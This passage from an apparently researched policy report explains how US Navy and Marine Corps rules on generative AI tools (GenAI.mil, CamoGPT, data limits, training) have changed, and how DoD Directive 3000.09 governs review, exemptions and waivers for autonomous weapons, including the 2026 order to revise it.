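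DoD counted 1.1 million unique users of GenAI.mil by February 2026. By September, about half a million were "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). These figures cover all of DoD, so they don't show how many sailors and Marines use the platform. They also measure use rather than the quality of the work.

### Data limits and exceptions

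It is not entirely clear which of the 2023 rules still apply. In its January 2026 message, the Marine Corps cited Rathbun's memo as authority for the move to GenAI.mil, although it had listed that memo as superseded in its 2024 guidance. The duty to check outputs still applies, because the Corps repeated it in the message, along with the rule that users are responsible for what they produce.

Rathbun had advised against using commercial models until approved controls existed. GenAI.mil arguably meets that condition for CUI, since it runs commercial models inside a government-approved environment. But Impact Level 5 concerns how well a system protects data, not how accurate its output is, so a model in that environment can still make errors in a fuel report.

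Users still may not enter classified information or protected health information, such as medical records, into GenAI.mil. Both naval documents of January 2026 also barred personally identifiable information (PII). But by late November the platform's authorization allowed 36 categories of PII, including names, home addresses and Social Security numbers, according to Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*. The guide treats this authorization as overriding the January Marine message.

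Marines still can't upload rosters freely, because in July 2026 the U.S. Marine Corps required a privacy impact assessment and approval for each specific use of PII or health information, "regardless of platform accreditation". As worded, that requirement would still apply if the rules on what the platform may process changed. The DON's own ban may also still apply. The department planned to update its January memo twice a year and may have lifted the ban, but the Marine guide doesn't mention the ban, and a Marine rule could not override it. "Medical information" is also one of the 36 permitted categories, while medical records remain barred, so a clerk recording that a Marine is on light duty after an injury has to decide whether the note is medical information or a medical record.

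Despite the move to one platform, the January Marine message lets Marines keep using CamoGPT and other approved systems for their approved purposes. A unit needs approval from the Deputy Commandant for Information before developing, buying or fielding a separate tool.

The DON's order that everyone move by April 30 appears stricter. The two are consistent if the order covers general-purpose chatbots for CUI and leaves specialized or classified tools alone. Semper Admin Portal's *CamoGPT and Other Approved AI Tools* explains the Marine rule similarly. CamoGPT could be most useful on the secret network, where it was available in 2024, because GenAI.mil still can't take classified material.

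In November 2026, the Marine Corps was putting into full production a chatbot, first prototyped at a hackathon, to support its community services app, according to *Marine Corps moving new chatbot prototyped at recent hackathon into full production* (Vincent, 2026).

According to the CamoGPT guide, Marines may not use the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for any official work. This is stricter than DoD's 2023 guidance, which allowed people to enter material cleared for public release. However, the guide is not an order, and the Corps allows an exception in training.

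### One report in 2023, 2024 and 2026

Suppose a sergeant in a logistics unit writes a weekly report on which trucks are fit to drive, using maintenance records marked as CUI.

In late 2023, the sergeant can't paste the records into ChatGPT because DoD's interim guidance forbids entering CUI in public tools. Removing the unit's name doesn't help, because everything entered must be cleared for public release. At most, the sergeant can ask for a generic outline of a readiness report and then fill it in by hand.

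In late 2024 the sergeant can sign up for CamoGPT and upload the records. The Marine Corps' October message gives drafting weekly situation reports as an example of its use. The alternative is NIPRGPT, though the sergeant may have to wait for an account. With either tool, the sergeant has to check the draft against the records. From December the sergeant must also consider whether to label the draft as partly AI-generated.

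In 2026 the sergeant uploads the same file to GenAI.mil on a government computer. In January, the sergeant has to delete any drivers' names first. By December, the platform can process names, but the unit needs an assessment and approval for that use, so deleting them is still quicker if the report doesn't need them. If the report also draws on a secret deployment plan, that part cannot go into GenAI.mil.

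The sergeant's duty to check the draft has hardly changed since 2023. If the model lists a truck with failed brakes as ready to drive and the sergeant signs the report, the sergeant is accountable for the error under all three sets of rules.

### Training and time savings

Users therefore need to know how these models fail. The Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026) requires a course that takes about 45 minutes. The course teaches awareness rather than technical skill, and aims to motivate Marines to keep experimenting with AI in a "risk-informed" way. GenAI.mil requires a government-enabled computer, so Marines who take the course on a personal device can use commercial chatbots for the practical exercises. Intermediate and advanced courses are due in fiscal year 2027.

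The DON has pointed sailors, Marines and civilians to free courses, including lectures at the Naval Postgraduate School and training on GenAI.mil. Its spring 2026 memo also asked them to record how much time AI saves them and announced a contest for the greatest measurable savings, SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Navy* reported. The article gives two examples of successful use. Lieutenant Jonathan Shepherd built a tool in under six weeks that ranks a ship's maintenance jobs by urgency. Shaele Baker, a resource specialist at a naval weapons center, said that automating purchase approvals let a small team work as if it were 30 percent larger.

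These gains are plausible, but time saved is a poor measure on its own. Checking a draft takes time, so a clerk who skips the check saves more time than one who does it, and no one may notice an error until long after the contest is over. The DON could correct for this by checking a sample of the finished work and subtracting the time needed to fix mistakes. Justin Fanelli, the department's chief technology officer and a signer of the memo, told SIGNAL Media that people should reinvest the time they save. They could spend some of it checking drafts.

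## Autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09

Most of the checking on a weapon that picks its own targets has to happen before anyone switches it on. The Department of Defense's rules for such weapons are in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, or Directive 3000.09, which Hicks approved in January 2023 to replace a 2012 version. The directive applies to every DoD component and covers a weapon from design to use in combat.

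The directive doesn't cover mines, although nobody chooses which ship a sea mine destroys. It also doesn't cover cyber weapons or unarmed vessels that steer themselves.

### Definitions

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target:

- An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator."
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects its own targets, but an operator can step in and stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The operator doesn't have to approve each shot.
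- A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, rank them and time its own shots.

A particular flotilla of enemy vessels counts as a specific group, but a type of vessel does not. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous if an officer sends it against four patrol boats that have just left a harbor, but autonomous if the officer sends it to find and attack any patrol boat of that class.

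The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that these definitions depend on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. An old gun that follows simple rules can therefore be autonomous, and a missile that uses modern AI can be semi-autonomous.

### The standard of human judgment

Directive 3000.09 requires that the design of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US government paper that called it a flexible term because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the circumstances.

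Human judgment in this sense covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control. A commander who sends an autonomous boat into a strait after confirming that no merchant ships are there has exercised some judgment, even if nobody approves the individual shots. The directive leaves DoD officials to decide whether that judgment is enough.

DoD has sometimes described the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 an official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. "In the loop" usually means that a person selects the targets. The directive does not require this, and it sets out how DoD can approve weapons that work without a person selecting the targets.

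Under the directive's engineering requirements, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt an operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off.

### The senior review

An autonomous weapon needs two special approvals unless it qualifies for an exemption. The ordinary rules for buying and testing weapons also apply.

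1. Before formal development, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They verify that the design allows for human judgment, takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and limits failures. They also look for a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.
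2. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the other two officials decide again. This time they want results, including realistic tests, adequate training, a finished legal review and a way to monitor the weapon in service. Tests must also have shown that programmers can correct unintended behavior quickly.

The Navy can do a good deal of work before the first approval, which comes before formal development. Formal development starts at Milestone B, a decision point in the acquisition process, for major programs and after the preliminary design review for others. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for review, told reporters in 2023 that the directive did not cover science and technology work and did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

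Fielding means operational use, even of a prototype, but not tests, exercises or experiments. A squadron could use an armed prototype boat in an exercise without the second approval but would need that approval before sending the boat on a real patrol. If the Navy later changed the boat's algorithms, targets or operating area so much that the earlier approval no longer covered it, the boat would have to go through both reviews again.

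Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, other crewed platforms or occupied installations against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by engaging materiel.
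- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for example by jamming its electronics.

Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's standards for testing and human judgment. If the Navy is unsure whether a weapon is exempt, it can ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, a panel of officials that advises on the reviews.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for "urgent military need". Only the three under secretaries and the vice chairman may request a waiver, so the Secretary of the Navy would have to persuade one of them. The waiver removes the two approvals but not the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the waiver a significant loophole. The directive gives the Deputy Secretary wide discretion because it doesn't define "urgent" or limit how long a waiver lasts.

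### The duties of the Navy Secretary and the CDAO

The Secretary of the Navy must submit any naval weapon that needs the senior review. The Secretary is also responsible for most of the work behind a submission, and must ensure that naval weapons are tested realistically, including against an enemy trying to defeat them. Testing continues after a weapon enters service because a software update could break a working safety feature.

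The Secretary must also certify that operators are trained to use the weapon with appropriate judgment and under the law of war. Crews need to know how to run the autonomy and where it fails. Naval lawyers and others must review the legality of each weapon the department intends to buy or modify, whether or not the weapon needs senior approval.

The CDAO monitors the AI in these weapons, advises the Secretary of Defense and issues guidance on testing. It sits on the working group but does not approve weapons. Since 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research, who takes part in the first approval, so it may now have more influence over that decision. The under secretary has no vote on fielding, which is decided after testing.

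The directive also repeats the five AI Ethical Principles and requires any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be consistent with them and with the 2022 responsible AI plan. In the first review, the senior officials verify that the program has plans to meet this requirement, and in the second, that the AI's deployment and use will meet it. A review could therefore stop a weapon because its AI failed to meet a principle, which is a stronger sanction than the 2022 plan provides on its own.

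Reviewers need tests to apply that sanction fairly. Under the directive, the CDAO and the under secretary for research and engineering must turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements". A test for "governable" might measure how quickly an operator can stop a boat that has begun to approach the wrong ship. The CDAO is short of responsible AI staff, so it has few specialists for this work.

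### A ship's gun and an uncrewed vessel

The following cases apply the directive's text to hypothetical weapons. They do not describe any decision by DoD.

A destroyer's close-in defense gun detects incoming missiles and fires at them automatically. An officer aboard doesn't select each missile but can stop the gun, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It needs no senior review because it defends a ship with people aboard, its targets are materiel, and the attack may come too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

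The Navy also wants an armed, uncrewed boat that patrols a strait, identifies enemy vessels and attacks them. This boat needs both approvals because it selects its own targets and searches for them rather than defending something. Giving an operator ashore a button to stop it would not remove that requirement, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defense.

Small changes to either weapon can change the result.

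| Weapon | Category | Senior review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gun on a crewed destroyer stops incoming missiles, with an officer able to halt it | Operator-supervised | No |
| Same gun defends an uncrewed boat from missiles, with an operator ashore able to halt it | Operator-supervised | No |
| Uncrewed boat hunts for enemy vessels and chooses which to attack | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Same boat attacks only the flotilla that an operator has selected and has no autonomous mode | Semi-autonomous | No |

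The gun on the uncrewed boat is exempt from the review only while an operator supervises it. If the enemy jams the radio link, the operator ashore can no longer stop the gun. A sensible design would make the gun cease fire when the link fails, but the boat would then lose its defense when it may be under attack. If the Navy wanted the gun to keep firing, it would have a hard time calling the gun operator-supervised and would probably need the review.

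The boat that attacks a selected flotilla raises a different problem. Its software may be able to choose targets, even if the Navy's procedures require an operator to do so. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a real example, the Altius drones made by the defense company Anduril. The drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack.

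The directive's exemption is based on the modes in which a weapon is "intended" to function, so a boat like this could avoid review. Combatant commanders, who run military operations, are not allowed to use it autonomously later without approval. That safeguard depends on people following the rule in wartime, when switching the boat to autonomous use might only require changing a software setting.

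Project Whiplash, a reported effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce fully autonomous weapons, according to Just Security.

### The public record of the review

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). But Hicks later said that DoD had used autonomous weapons for decades, and named Aegis destroyers and the Phalanx, a close-in defense gun. Defensive systems like these generally fit the exemptions. Programs may also have avoided designs that needed review, or no such design may have reached formal development.

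DoD became less open after the 2023 revision. Its spokespersons told DefenseScoop they could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. In August 2023 a senior official said "We have started that process", but added that the details were classified. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. The public therefore does not know whether the Navy or Marine Corps has submitted a weapon for review.

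Congress has used its annual defense policy acts to require more information from DoD. The fiscal year 2024 act requires DoD to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain the change. The fiscal year 2025 act requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires DoD to notify congressional committees within 30 days of each waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

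This law may have a gap because it covers waivers "under" Directive 3000.09 or a successor. The senior review doesn't appear to be required by statute, so the waiver board from Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy could probably waive it too. DoD could then argue that it issued the waiver under the strategy, not the directive, and didn't have to tell Congress.

### The 2026 order to revise the directive

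President Trump ordered Hegseth on June 5, 2026, to update the directive within 90 days and DoD to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). This schedule is much faster than the previous one. Horowitz had attributed the 2023 revision to a rule that DoD reissue, update or cancel its directives every 10 years.

The memorandum doesn't say which provisions to change. The update must fit a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but that policy also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that people can control. Hegseth could comply by dropping one of the approvals or by tightening a test requirement. He would also have to decide how to handle the directive's references to the 2022 responsible AI plan, since "responsible AI" has a different meaning in his strategy.

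Annual reviews would help the rules keep up with the technology, but they could make planning harder for the Navy. A new vessel takes years to develop, so the directive might change between a program's first approval and its second.

The 90 days ended on September 3. DoD does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. DoD could have changed the directive without a public announcement, because the law requires it only to notify Congress.

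Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the order a week after Trump signed it. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and questioned whether DoD had done enough analysis to revise the policy in 90 days. He also argued that US forces could lose access to bases abroad after an accident, which would give an adversary a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon.

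That argument applies especially well to a navy that depends on foreign ports. If an enemy decoy led an uncrewed boat to sink a local fishing vessel, the host government might close its harbor to every American ship. But Gallego was responding to what a fast revision might remove, not to a draft. He asked for answers by June 26 to six questions, including whether DoD had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory.

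Horowitz, who worked on the directive's 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was less worried about an update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he favored a law that put people at the center of decisions to use force.

A July article in Just Security accepts the directive's basic structure and argues for narrower changes. It recommends that DoD clarify the terms that are hardest to apply to new weapons, beginning with "specific target group". In its example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may search for the individual tanks or whether doing so would count as selecting targets themselves.

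A flotilla can also scatter, possibly among fishing boats. A clearer rule might let a semi-autonomous weapon pursue only the vessels it has tracked continuously since the operator selected them. That would settle a practical question for naval designers without changing the senior review.

The second proposed clarification concerns AI agents that plan an attack and recommend it to a commander. These agents may never fire a weapon, so it is unclear where they fit in definitions built around weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues that the software linking sensors, decisions and weapons should itself be treated as a weapon system. This would cover errors that begin long before a ship launches a missile. It could also require the same few senior officials to review a great deal of ordinary planning software, unless DoD drew the new definition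 carefully.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the next defense policy act would write the existing review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also spell out what human judgment requires, including a way for people to intervene and records of how the system selected its targets. If Congress enacted that text, neither a revised directive nor Hegseth's waiver board could abolish the review.

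The draft relies on DoD's operational testing office to confirm that weapons work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association reported that DoD's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

DoD is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programs. It aims to have the command initially operating by October 1, 2027, and is seeking "service-like authorities" for it from Congress, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The 2023 directive makes the Secretary of the Navy responsible for testing naval weapons and submitting them for review, while most combatant commanders are responsible only for their use. If the new command starts buying its own armed boats, DoD will have to decide whether the Secretary or the command tests them and submits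 them for review.
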